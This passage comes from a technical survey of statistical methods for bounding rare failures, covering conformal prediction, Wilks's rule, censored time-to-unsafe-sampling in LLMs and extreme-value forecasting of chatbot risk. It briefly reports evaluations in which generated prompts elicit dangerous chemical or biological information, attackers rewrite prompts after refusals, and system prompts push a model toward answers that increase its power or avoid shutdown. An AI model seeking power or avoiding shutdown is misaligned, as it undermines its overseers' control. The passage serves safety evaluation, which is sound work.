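Kotte also set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, for example choosing a cut-off on news articles and then extracting names from social media posts. The models missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A 7-billion-parameter model had an average error rate of 46% on the posts it answered. In the two transfers that met the target, the model answered almost nothing. The bounds apply only to documents from the same distribution as the data used to set the cut-off, so these results don't contradict them.

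An adaptive method that moved the cut-off as results came in also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, at each of seven adjustment speeds. A monitor based on betting met the target in all 16, because it lets the model answer only while the wealth accumulated from its bets supports doing so. On two easier streams, where the target was within reach, it still let the model answer 65% to 97% of the documents. However, the monitor needs the correct answer for every document, including those on which the model abstained, and a company that checks every document by hand has less need for a model to extract the data. Kotte proves that if feedback covers only the answered documents, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes.

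### Losses without a maximum

Every bound in this section requires a known maximum loss. If the company wants to limit the average dollar cost of extraction errors, and that cost has no fixed maximum, the Bahadur–Savage theorem from *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956) rules out any useful distribution-free bound on the mean.

Adding a very rare, expensive event can raise any distribution's average cost to, say, $1 million per document. A valid 95% bound must then be at least $1 million in 95% of tests on the altered distribution. Because the event almost never appears in the test data, the bound must also be at least $1 million in almost 95% of tests on the original distribution. The same argument works for any amount. Bates and colleagues state that a bound valid for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean must be infinite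 with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that the theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue, so stopping rules don't avoid the problem. Even if the tester knows that the mean is one of two particular values, no finite sample is enough to tell them apart reliably for every distribution.

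Bates and colleagues consider limiting the loss's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) instead of the loss. This gives a finite bound with enough data, but the limit again excludes rare events by assumption. If the loss is a fixed amount when an event of probability p occurs and zero otherwise, its squared coefficient of variation is 1/p − 1. Limiting the coefficient to 10 therefore rules out any such event rarer than one in 101.

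The usual solution is to pick a maximum loss K, record any larger loss as K, and divide by K so that every loss lies between 0 and 1. If 1,000 invoices produce no costly errors, the relative-entropy bound on the average capped loss is 0.3% of K, which is about $30 per invoice with a cap of $10,000 and about $3,000 with a cap of $1 million. The tester has to choose the cap without looking at the results, since the largest loss in a sample may be far below the largest possible one.

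The capped bound excludes the part of each loss above the cap. Suppose one invoice in 20,000 has a misread decimal point that costs $10 million. This error adds $500 to the average cost per invoice, and a test of 1,000 invoices has a 95% chance of missing it. With a $10,000 cap, it adds only 50 cents, so the $30 bound is correct for the average capped cost but far below the actual average.

An F1 loss has a natural maximum of 1 only because it ignores the consequences of errors. Missing a patient's drug dose can count the same as missing a middle initial. Bates and colleagues suggest weighting errors by severity, with a loss of 100 for failing to flag a stroke on a brain scan and 0.1 for failing to list a normal result. The maximum loss is then 100, and the margin, measured in the same units, grows with it. A cap is easier to defend when something enforces it. If the payment system rejects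 any transfer above $10,000 without human approval, the cap on direct payments holds as long as the approvers catch the errors. It doesn't cover indirect costs such as a lawsuit.

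## How many responses before an unsafe one: conformal prediction

A bound on an average loss requires a known maximum loss, because one enormous loss can change the average. Conformal prediction doesn't require a maximum because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a tester has recorded n scores, and the next score is exchangeable with them. Each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 recorded scores, this probability is at most 1%.

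The same argument works for other ranks. To find a limit that the next score will respect with probability at least 1 − α, sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next score is at or below this limit with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 99 scores and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th score.

Split conformal prediction uses this limit to put a bound around the output of any predictive model. As Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it, the tester fits the model on one part of the data and calibrates it on the rest. Suppose a model predicts how much each of an agent's tasks will cost. The tester runs 99 new tasks and records how much each cost exceeded its prediction. If the 95th smallest overrun is $12, the next task will cost at most its predicted cost plus $12, with probability at least 95%.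 This holds even if the model is very inaccurate, although larger overruns make the bound looser. The calibration tasks have to be new because models usually predict their training data better than new data, which would make the overruns too small.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are heavy-tailed. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the rank of the next score is uniformly distributed whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose the chance that an overrun exceeds x dollars is 1/√x, for any x above 1. The mean is infinite, so Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities give no useful bound, but the 100th overrun still has only a 1% chance of being the largest so far. The guarantee does not limit how far a new overrun can exceed the previous record. In this example, half of the overruns that break the record are more than four times the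 old record, and a tenth are more than 100 times it.

### A warning system tuned on 30 dangerous examples

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the rank argument to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. A forecasting program predicts where nearby cars will go, and the system issues a warning if the predicted distance is below a cut-off. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, so a dangerous situation can have a large predicted distance. The aim is to miss at most 5% of dangerous situations while avoiding constant warnings.

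The method calibrates the cut-off on dangerous situations only. With 30 of them, the system warns whenever the predicted distance is no greater than the largest among the 30. It misses a new dangerous situation only if the predicted distance exceeds all 30, which happens with probability at most 1/31, or 3.2%. Nineteen examples would be just enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. Luo and colleagues prove that with only nine, any method based on the ordering of the distances must give false alarms in at least half of safe situations to meet that 5% guarantee.

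Luo and colleagues tested the method on two driving datasets, calibrating with about 50 to 70 dangerous examples. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and on one dataset false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. For a robot predicting its own failed grasps, with a target miss rate of 5%, the method had a 5% miss rate and an 11% false alarm rate. When they replaced the robot's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate still met the target, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. As with the confidence scores in Kotte's study, a poor score makes the method less useful but still valid.

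### The calibration set in hand

The 5% guarantee is an average over both the calibration examples the tester happened to collect and the case that comes next. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) describes it as coverage across all samples of n calibration cases plus one new case. With the particular cut-off the tester sets, the system's miss rate may be higher than 5%.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) shows that if the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the share of new scores at or below the limit follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. When the limit is the largest of n scores, the chance that the miss rate, the share of new scores above the limit, is more than ε is (1 − ε)^n. A warning system calibrated on 30 dangerous examples therefore has a 21% chance of missing more than 5% of dangerous situations, and a 4% chance of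 missing more than 10%.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the miss rate varied over 100 random splits of one driving dataset. At a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014, which they call very low, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Some of that variation arises because each test set contains few dangerous situations, so the true miss rates varied less.

They point out that the averaged guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet, since a driver will rarely face more than one collision. A fleet's failures may be correlated, and because the company calibrates the system once and installs it in every car, an unlucky calibration set affects all of them.

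A company can instead ask for 95% confidence that its particular system misses at most 5% of dangerous situations. Luo and colleagues argue that such guarantees need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed miss rate. That is about 600 examples here, using the simplified Hoeffding formula. Using the largest score as the cut-off requires only 59 examples, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%, just under the 5% chance of error that the company allows.

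Nuclear engineers know this as Wilks's rule, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. They simulate a reactor accident 59 times with randomly varied inputs and record an output such as the peak temperature. The probability that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 4.8%, so the largest result is above it with more than 95% confidence. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

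Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, checked the rule on a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. They drew 1,000 sets of 58 values, one fewer than engineers normally use. The largest value was above 27.7 in 949 of the sets, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But the largest value ranged from 22.6 to 132.3 across the sets, so the rule gave a valid bound but not a precise estimate.

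Using a lower-ranked value makes the bound less variable but takes more runs. Using the second-largest value takes 93 runs, and using the fourth-largest takes 153. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that for a normal distribution, the largest of 59 values overestimates the 95th percentile by 41% on average, while the fourth-largest of 153 overestimates it by 21%. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their laboratory's safety analyses.

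The table shows how many scores each guarantee needs if the limit is the largest of them.

| Share of new cases allowed above the limit | Averaged over calibration sets | With 95% confidence for the set in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

A tester who uses the smaller number has about a 37% chance of getting a limit that new cases exceed more often than the target allows. The larger numbers match the exact binomial bound for a test without failures, because both calculations use the chance that n independent cases all avoid an event of probability ε.

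Suppose 999 simulated accidents all stay below a reactor's temperature limit. The averaged guarantee means that, before the test, the chance of getting 999 acceptable runs and then an unacceptable one was at most 0.1%. Like the earlier bound on the cost of an agent's next run, this 0.1% is not an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The high-confidence guarantee does provide one, which is 0.30%. Pál and Makai warn that meeting a 95% standard with 95% confidence does not rule out rare events above the limit, and they recommend stricter standards.

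### Pass/fail scores

Conformal guarantees are easy to misread when the score is only 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that several robot safety papers made this mistake, including the one by Vincent and colleagues.

With 59 runs and no failures, the method predicts that the next run will pass. With even one failure, it predicts "pass or fail", which is always correct but uninformative. A robot that fails 20% of the time will almost always get a "pass or fail" prediction, so the method is correct far more than 95% of the time without showing that the failure rate is low. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem guarantees the prediction but does not estimate the failure rate, and they recommend binomial intervals instead.

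Their objection is right about testers who report a 5% bound whatever the runs show, but not about a rule that certifies the robot only after 59 clean runs and otherwise reports a bound of 100%. That rule is the exact binomial test, so conformal prediction adds nothing for pass/fail results. It is more useful when the score can take many values.

### Predicting when a prompt will first fail

Each time a user asks a chatbot for a different answer, there is another chance of getting an unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how many responses a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe one, a number called the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. For each new prompt x, the method gives a lower bound, L(x), and aims for T to be at least L(x) for 90% of prompts. A company could use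 the bound to limit how often users regenerate an answer, or to apply stricter checks to prompts with low bounds.

If responses are independent, T depends only on the per-prompt failure probability, p(x). The probability that the first L − 1 responses are all safe is (1 − p(x))^(L − 1), which stays above 90% until L reaches about 0.105/p(x). A prompt that produces an unsafe response once in 1,000 times therefore has a bound of 106, although the first unsafe response takes 1,000 attempts on average.

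The method also allows responses to the same prompt to depend on one another, as when an attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal. The bound then applies only to the attack procedure used in calibration. The prompts must still be independent draws from one distribution.

Most prompts never fail within the number of responses testers can sample. If testers sample ten responses from a prompt that fails once in a million, they have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing a failure. If they see none, they know only that T is greater than ten. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and the same problem arises in medical trials when patients are still alive at the end. Recording T as ten would make the bounds much too low, and discarding these prompts would leave a sample made up mostly of risky ones.

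Davidov and colleagues first train a model to estimate a prompt's failure probability from its text. For any chosen probability τ, they convert this estimate into a bound, the number of responses before which the prompt should fail with probability τ. Raising τ raises every prompt's bound. If the model were perfect, τ = 10% would give the right bounds, but its estimates may be wrong. They therefore calibrate by looking for the largest τ at which no more than 10% of prompts fail before their bound.

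### Correcting for prompts that were not run long enough

To find out whether a prompt fails before its bound, testers may have to sample as many responses as the bound allows. They can do this for only some prompts, and those with short bounds take fewer samples to check. To correct for this uneven selection, the method weights each checked prompt by the inverse of its chance of being checked.

Suppose 1,000 prompts have a bound of 100 responses and another 1,000 have a bound of 400. The testers check all of the first group and a random quarter of the second. They find 80 early failures in the first group and 30 in the sample from the second. Each of the 30 represents four prompts, so the estimated share of early failures is (80 + 4 × 30)/2,000, or 10%. Without this weighting, it would be 110/1,250, or 8.8%.

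The testers have to set each prompt's run length before they see any of its responses. If they stopped early on prompts whose responses looked safe, the run length would depend on T and the weights would no longer correct the estimate. The testers choose the probabilities themselves, so they know the weights exactly. Medical researchers usually have to estimate the weights because they don't control when patients leave a trial.

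Large weights make the estimate unreliable. In the simplest design, testers draw a random stopping point for each prompt without looking at it. If the stopping points average 100 responses, a prompt whose bound is 1,000 has about a one in 23,000 chance of a stopping point that high, so a single early failure would count as 23,000 prompts.

The optimised design either runs a prompt up to its longest candidate bound or does not run it at all. A shorter run could not establish whether the prompt fails early, and a longer one would waste responses. The average weight is smallest within the budget when the chance of running a prompt is inversely proportional to the square root of its bound, capped at 100%.

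For example, suppose half of the prompts have a bound of 100 and half have a bound of 900, with an average budget of 75 responses per prompt. Splitting the budget equally between the groups means checking 75% of the first and 8.3% of the second, with an average weight of 6.7. The optimised design checks 37.5% and 12.5%, which lowers the average weight to 5.3. Davidov and colleagues show that, when every prompt is equally likely to fail early, the variance of the estimate rises linearly with the average weight.

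They also cap the bounds, because a very large bound would require a very large weight. If no weight may exceed γ, the cap is γ times the average number of responses per prompt.

### The theorem and the experiments

The theorem gives a high-confidence guarantee for the calibration set in hand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new prompts for which T is at least L(x) is no less than

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n),

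where n is the number of calibration prompts. The square root is the slack, the amount by which the true share may fall below the target. It shrinks slowly as n grows and increases with the maximum weight.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 99,442 sentences. A small Llama model completed the second half of each sentence, and a classifier labelled the completions as toxic or not. They used about 19,900 prompts for calibration with a maximum weight of 2. At 95% confidence, this gives a slack of 4.4 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees 85.6% coverage. The measured coverage, the share of test prompts that did not fail early, was close to 90% at every budget from ten to 1,200 responses per prompt, so the slack overstated the error in this experiment. Coverage varied little over five repetitions.

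The uncalibrated model was too cautious on this dataset, and its bounds were shorter than necessary. The design with random stopping points gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimised bounds were valid at every budget and grew longer as the budget increased, eventually exceeding the uncalibrated ones. Because of the cap, no bound could exceed 2,400 responses even at the largest budget. A prompt with a true bound of 2,400 fails about once in 23,000 responses, so the method could not distinguish it from a prompt that fails once in a million.

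The researchers also simulated 100,000 prompts with known failure probabilities. Nine-tenths of the prompts failed between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 responses, giving ideal bounds of about 105 to 1,050. The rest failed between once in 100,000 and once in a million, giving ideal bounds of about 10,500 to 105,000. The uncalibrated model missed the 90% target, while the optimised method met it with the least variation of any method they tried. The researchers describe the optimised method's bounds as comparable to the ideal ones at large budgets. But with 1,200 responses per prompt and a maximum weight of 10, the bounds were capped at 12,000, so nearly all prompts in the safer tenth received bounds below their ideal ones. The slack was also larger in the simulation, at 11.7 points, despite the 45,000 calibration prompts.

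These budgets cover only calibration. Training the model on RealToxicityPrompts took 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the 30 million responses in the experiment. Once trained and calibrated, the model gives a bound for a new prompt without generating any responses.

Counting failures takes far fewer responses if every prompt can have the same limit. Testers could sample up to 100 responses from each of 299 prompts, at most 29,900 in total. If none is unsafe, the exact binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of prompts would produce an unsafe response within 100 attempts. The theorem cannot certify anything close to 1% with 19,900 calibration prompts, because its slack alone would be 3.2 percentage points even if testers checked every prompt and found no early failures. If the limits were fixed in advance, the binomial bound for the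 same result would be 0.015%. The conformal method is therefore better suited to giving different prompts different limits than to certifying that failures are rare.

### What a 90% bound can hide

The guarantee averages over prompts, so it can fail every time for a small group of them. Suppose 5% of prompts always produce an unsafe first response, but the model gives them a bound of 100. If 5% of the other prompts produce an unsafe response before their bound, the overall share of early failures is 9.75%, which meets the 10% limit. Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% guarantee need not hold among prompts selected for their high or low bounds. A company that waives its safety checks for the 5% of prompts with the highest bounds might be waiving them for the group that always fails.

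Testers can calibrate separately for groups that they define in advance, as Luo and colleagues did by using only dangerous situations. Each group needs its own calibration examples, with at least 19 for a 5% guarantee that holds on average, or 59 for one that holds with 95% confidence. *Design-based conformal prediction* notes that no conformal method can generally guarantee coverage for every exact input, so testers cannot narrow the groups down to individual prompts.

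The bound also treats all unsafe responses alike. A mildly rude completion ends the count just as instructions for a weapon would, and the bound does not limit the harm from prompts that fail early. The count depends on the classifier. As with the earlier bounds, the guarantee lapses if users start sending different kinds of prompts, unless the method corrects for the change.

The number of calibration scores, n, also limits how small α can usefully be. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the required position k is n + 1, but there are only n scores. Conformal methods then set the upper bound to infinity, which is valid but useless in practice, as *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. For the number of responses before a failure, the equivalent is a lower bound of one, which is true of every prompt. With 19,900 calibration prompts, even the averaged guarantee cannot go below about one prompt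 in 20,000. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a way to reach a smaller α by fitting a curve to the highest calibration scores, but the resulting coverage is approximate and depends on assumptions about the tail.

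## Forecasting a chatbot's failures at deployment scale: extreme-value theory

With 1,000 scores, a conformal limit cannot cover an event rarer than about one in 1,000, and an exact binomial bound cannot fall below about three in 1,000. To estimate the risk of rarer failures, evaluators have to assume something about the part of the distribution that their sample did not reach. Extreme-value theory lets them assume that, far enough out, the tail takes one of a few known shapes, as it does for most familiar distributions. Jones and colleagues use this theory to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 prompts will be from measurements on 1,000 or fewer. Because the method extrapolates a tail shape, it is not distribution-free, and it produces a forecast rather than an upper confidence bound.

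### The shape of a tail

Suppose a quantity exceeds x with probability e^(−x), as exponential waiting times do. The largest of n independent draws is below log n + x with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches

exp(−e^(−x))

as n grows. (All logarithms here are natural.) The largest value therefore rises like log n, while its scatter around log n settles into a fixed shape called the Gumbel distribution.

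The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem generalises this example. If the largest of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into any fixed shape that is not a single point, that shape belongs to one of three families. One formula covers all three:

exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

where ξ is the tail index and ξ = 0 stands for the Gumbel formula above.

| Tail index | Law for the largest value | Tail | Examples |
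|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | Heavy, falling like a power of x | Pareto, Cauchy |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Falls faster than any power of x | Exponential, normal |
| ξ < 0 | Weibull | Stops at a finite maximum | Uniform |

A companion theorem describes all the values above a high cut-off u, which gives a statistician more data than the maximum alone. Among draws that exceed u, the share that exceed it by more than x is approximately

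(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−x/σ) when ξ = 0.

This is the generalized Pareto law, with the same tail index ξ and a scale σ that depends on the cut-off. If ξ is at least 1/2, the variance is infinite, and if ξ is at least 1, the mean is infinite too. The agent costs in an earlier example, which exceeded x dollars with probability 1/x^1.5, have a tail index of 2/3.

Both theorems need the same regularity condition. Let b(t) be the value that one draw in t exceeds on average. As t grows, the increase from b(t) to b(ty), divided by a scale that may depend on t, must approach (y^ξ − 1)/ξ for every y, or log y when ξ = 0. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, notes that such a condition holds for all common continuous distributions, though it fails for some that can be constructed.

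The more practical difficulty is that the condition describes a limit and doesn't determine how far out the limiting shape begins. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, point out that the tail index of normal data approaches its theoretical value of zero so slowly that the fitted index is negative in practice.

### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

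Jones and colleagues start by measuring the per-prompt failure probability, p, for each of m test prompts. If failure means producing one particular answer, a single pass through the model gives its probability, however small. Otherwise, testers have to sample many responses. Each probability then becomes a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a line fitted to the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

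The method assumes that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Under this assumption, log S(ψ) should be close to a straight line, aψ + b, in the tail, with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They expect a similar pattern here because searching more prompts for a bad one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try a linear fit, but it doesn't prove that the fit is right.

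They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores, treating the i-th highest of m as a score that about i prompts in m exceed. Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last formula with −b in place of +b, which does not follow from the line before it.

Suppose the ten highest scores from 1,000 tested prompts lie exactly on a line. One prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The logarithm of S falls from −4.61 to −6.91 while the score rises from −2.63 to −2.22, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.5 and Q is −1.41. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−Q)) gives a forecast failure probability of 1.7% for the riskiest prompt.

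The same calculation with the printed sign gives 99.6%. The sign is presumably a misprint, because forecasts that far off would have produced much larger errors than Jones and colleagues report.

On this line, −log p falls by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast value of p for the riskiest prompt is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 6.5% among a million and 45% among a billion.

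Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the failure probability of the riskiest prompt, which the example has just forecast. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some level. In the example, only one prompt in 2.4 billion fails more than half the time. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one response. Averaging p over the fitted tail gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, so 100,000 uses have about a 12% chance of at least one failure. About nine-tenths of that failure rate is extrapolated, because it comes from prompts riskier than any of the 1,000 tested.

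### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues repeatedly drew a small evaluation set and a separate, larger deployment set from these prompts, then compared the forecast from the first with the result measured on the second. They also tested whether some system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its power or avoided shutdown.

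The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Jones and colleagues call it log-normal because it assumes −log p is log-normal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
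| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten.

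The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The line is safer, but its 34% is still far above the 5% allowed for a 95% upper confidence bound. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates with their forecasts and list such estimates as future work.

Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the line's average error on worst-query risk by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal fit's by only 0.08. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the line's error, but a developer with only one evaluation set can't do this.

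The very small errors on misaligned choices are partly due to easy cases, where some system prompt in the evaluation set already makes the misaligned answer likely and there is little left to forecast. On questions where no system prompt in the set had pushed the misaligned answer's probability above 50%, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The two methods had similar errors for scores averaged over random sets of ten questions.

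Most of these tests counted only one fixed answer, or one key word within it, as a failure. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and counted any response containing the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce a failure more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. Such a choice can be correct even when the forecasts have large errors, because it depends only on which forecast is higher.

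The deployment sets were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets, but extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic spans more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because this "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". The effect of the extra extrapolation depends on the tail index.

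### How much depends on the tail index

The line fixes the tail index of the scores, ξ, at zero. The next table uses generalized Pareto curves with other values of ξ instead. Every curve passes through the two points used in the worked example, at one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000.

| Tail index of the scores | Forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts | Riskiest of a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
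| −0.1 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 97% |

The ten highest scores are too few to distinguish these curves. In Belzile and Davison's large-sample formula, the standard estimate of ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the cut-off. That is about 0.32 for ten scores when ξ is zero, and every ξ in the table is within one standard error of zero. Narrowing a 95% interval to ±0.1 would take about 380 scores above the cut-off, or 38,000 prompts if the cut-off leaves the top 1%. Even then, the forecast for a million prompts could be anywhere from 1.5% to 27%.

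A tail index of exactly zero does not guarantee a straight line either. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, one in 100 would exceed 2.33 and one in 1,000 would exceed 3.09. A line through those points puts the one-in-a-billion score at 7.7, but the true value is 6.0. The forecast is too high because a normal tail falls faster than an exponential one. It would be too low for a tail that falls more slowly than an exponential one.

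Statisticians can check a tail fit with a mean-excess plot or a stability plot. A mean-excess plot shows the average amount by which values exceed a cut-off, for a range of cut-offs, and should become straight where the generalized Pareto law holds. A stability plot shows the estimated tail index over the same range and should level off. These plots can reveal that a cut-off is too low or that the tail bends within the range of the data.

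Stability plots are hard to read, partly because neighbouring points use mostly the same data. Belzile and Davison warn that the plots "provide no assurance that the model fits adequately" and recommend also checking the fit in the upper tail. They review more than 40 ways of choosing a cut-off and find none that is best for every distribution. On 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua, the methods gave cut-offs ranging from 13.6 mm, with 663 values above it, to 47.6 mm, with 54. Belzile and Davison recommend at least 20 values above the cut-off, twice as many as Jones and colleagues use, although fitting a line with a fixed tail index leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

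A confidence interval for the tail index still depends on assumptions about the tail. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, study tails that may depart from a power law by a limited amount. They prove that an interval valid for all such tails must be wide enough to cover the largest bias these departures could cause. In their simulations, intervals that ignored this bias contained the true value far less often than they should have. Their own intervals are valid, but the user must supply the limit on the departures, which cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions. The same applies to their intervals for extreme quantiles, the kind of quantity that Jones and colleagues forecast.

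### One prompt in a million that always fails

Suppose one in a million prompts belongs to a hidden group on which the chatbot in the worked example always fails. A sample of 1,000 prompts includes none of them with probability 0.999999^1000, or 99.9%. When that happens, the ten highest scores, the fitted line and all the forecasts are the same as before.

For a million prompts, the forecast from the fitted line is still that the riskiest one fails 6.5% of the time, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them always fails. For ten million prompts the forecast is 16%, although they almost certainly include a prompt that always fails. Such a prompt has an infinite score, which has zero probability under the fitted line.

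The pocket raises this chatbot's failure rate from 1.3 to 2.3 in a million. The same pocket would cause a much larger relative error for a chatbot that looked safer. If the forecast from that chatbot's measured tail were one in a billion, the true rate would be about 1,000 times higher.

No diagnostic can detect a pocket that the sample missed, because the plots and intervals use only the sampled scores. To have a 95% chance of including at least one prompt from a one-in-a-million pocket, the tester would need about three million prompts. The diagnostics can detect a more common pocket. If one prompt in 200 always failed, about five of the 1,000 test prompts would fail every time, and the highest scores would jump away from the line.

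The regularity condition rules out only some of these cases. It excludes a pocket in which every prompt fails with probability exactly 1, because the highest score in a large enough sample is then always the same. But a pocket whose failure probabilities vary smoothly between 90% and 99% can satisfy the condition. The limiting tail shape then appears only among prompts rarer than one in a million, which a sample of 1,000 almost never includes.

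Any distribution-free bound has to allow for such pockets, just as a bound on an uncapped loss has to allow for large losses that the test missed. A test of 1,000 prompts misses a pocket of one prompt in 10,000 about 90% of the time. A valid 95% bound can therefore fall below one in 10,000 in at most about 5.5% of tests (0.05 divided by 0.905), even on a chatbot with no pocket. A method that regularly reports 1.3 in a million from 1,000 prompts must be assuming that there are no such pockets.

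The exact binomial bound makes no such assumption. After 1,000 responses without a failure, it is correct whether or not the one-in-a-million pocket exists, but it is more than 1,000 times the true failure rate.

An extreme-value distribution fitted with a tail index below zero has a maximum, which later events can exceed. In the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, temperatures exceeded the maximum allowed by distributions fitted to earlier data, according to *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023). Fischer (2023), in *The record-shattering 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, notes that widely used methods implied that such an event would never happen. Even after allowing for a warming climate, the estimated probability was zero or close to it. Climatologists watch many places for many years, so they should expect to see some very rare events, but not events that are truly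 impossible.

### Tests on real prompts

Researchers continued to use and test the approach in 2026. Angell and colleagues, for example, apply extreme-value theory to forecast the riskiest of a set of unseen requests. The most direct test is in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which used real user prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat dataset and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

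In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 2,050 others would be, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it shows that a forecast can fail even when the deployment set is only about eight times the size of the evaluation set.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from the ranks of the highest scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its average on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. This makes forecasts from ten scores too high on average, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that underestimates were the minority. The second comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt that the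 deployment set contains, as with the hidden pocket, and it always makes the forecast too low.

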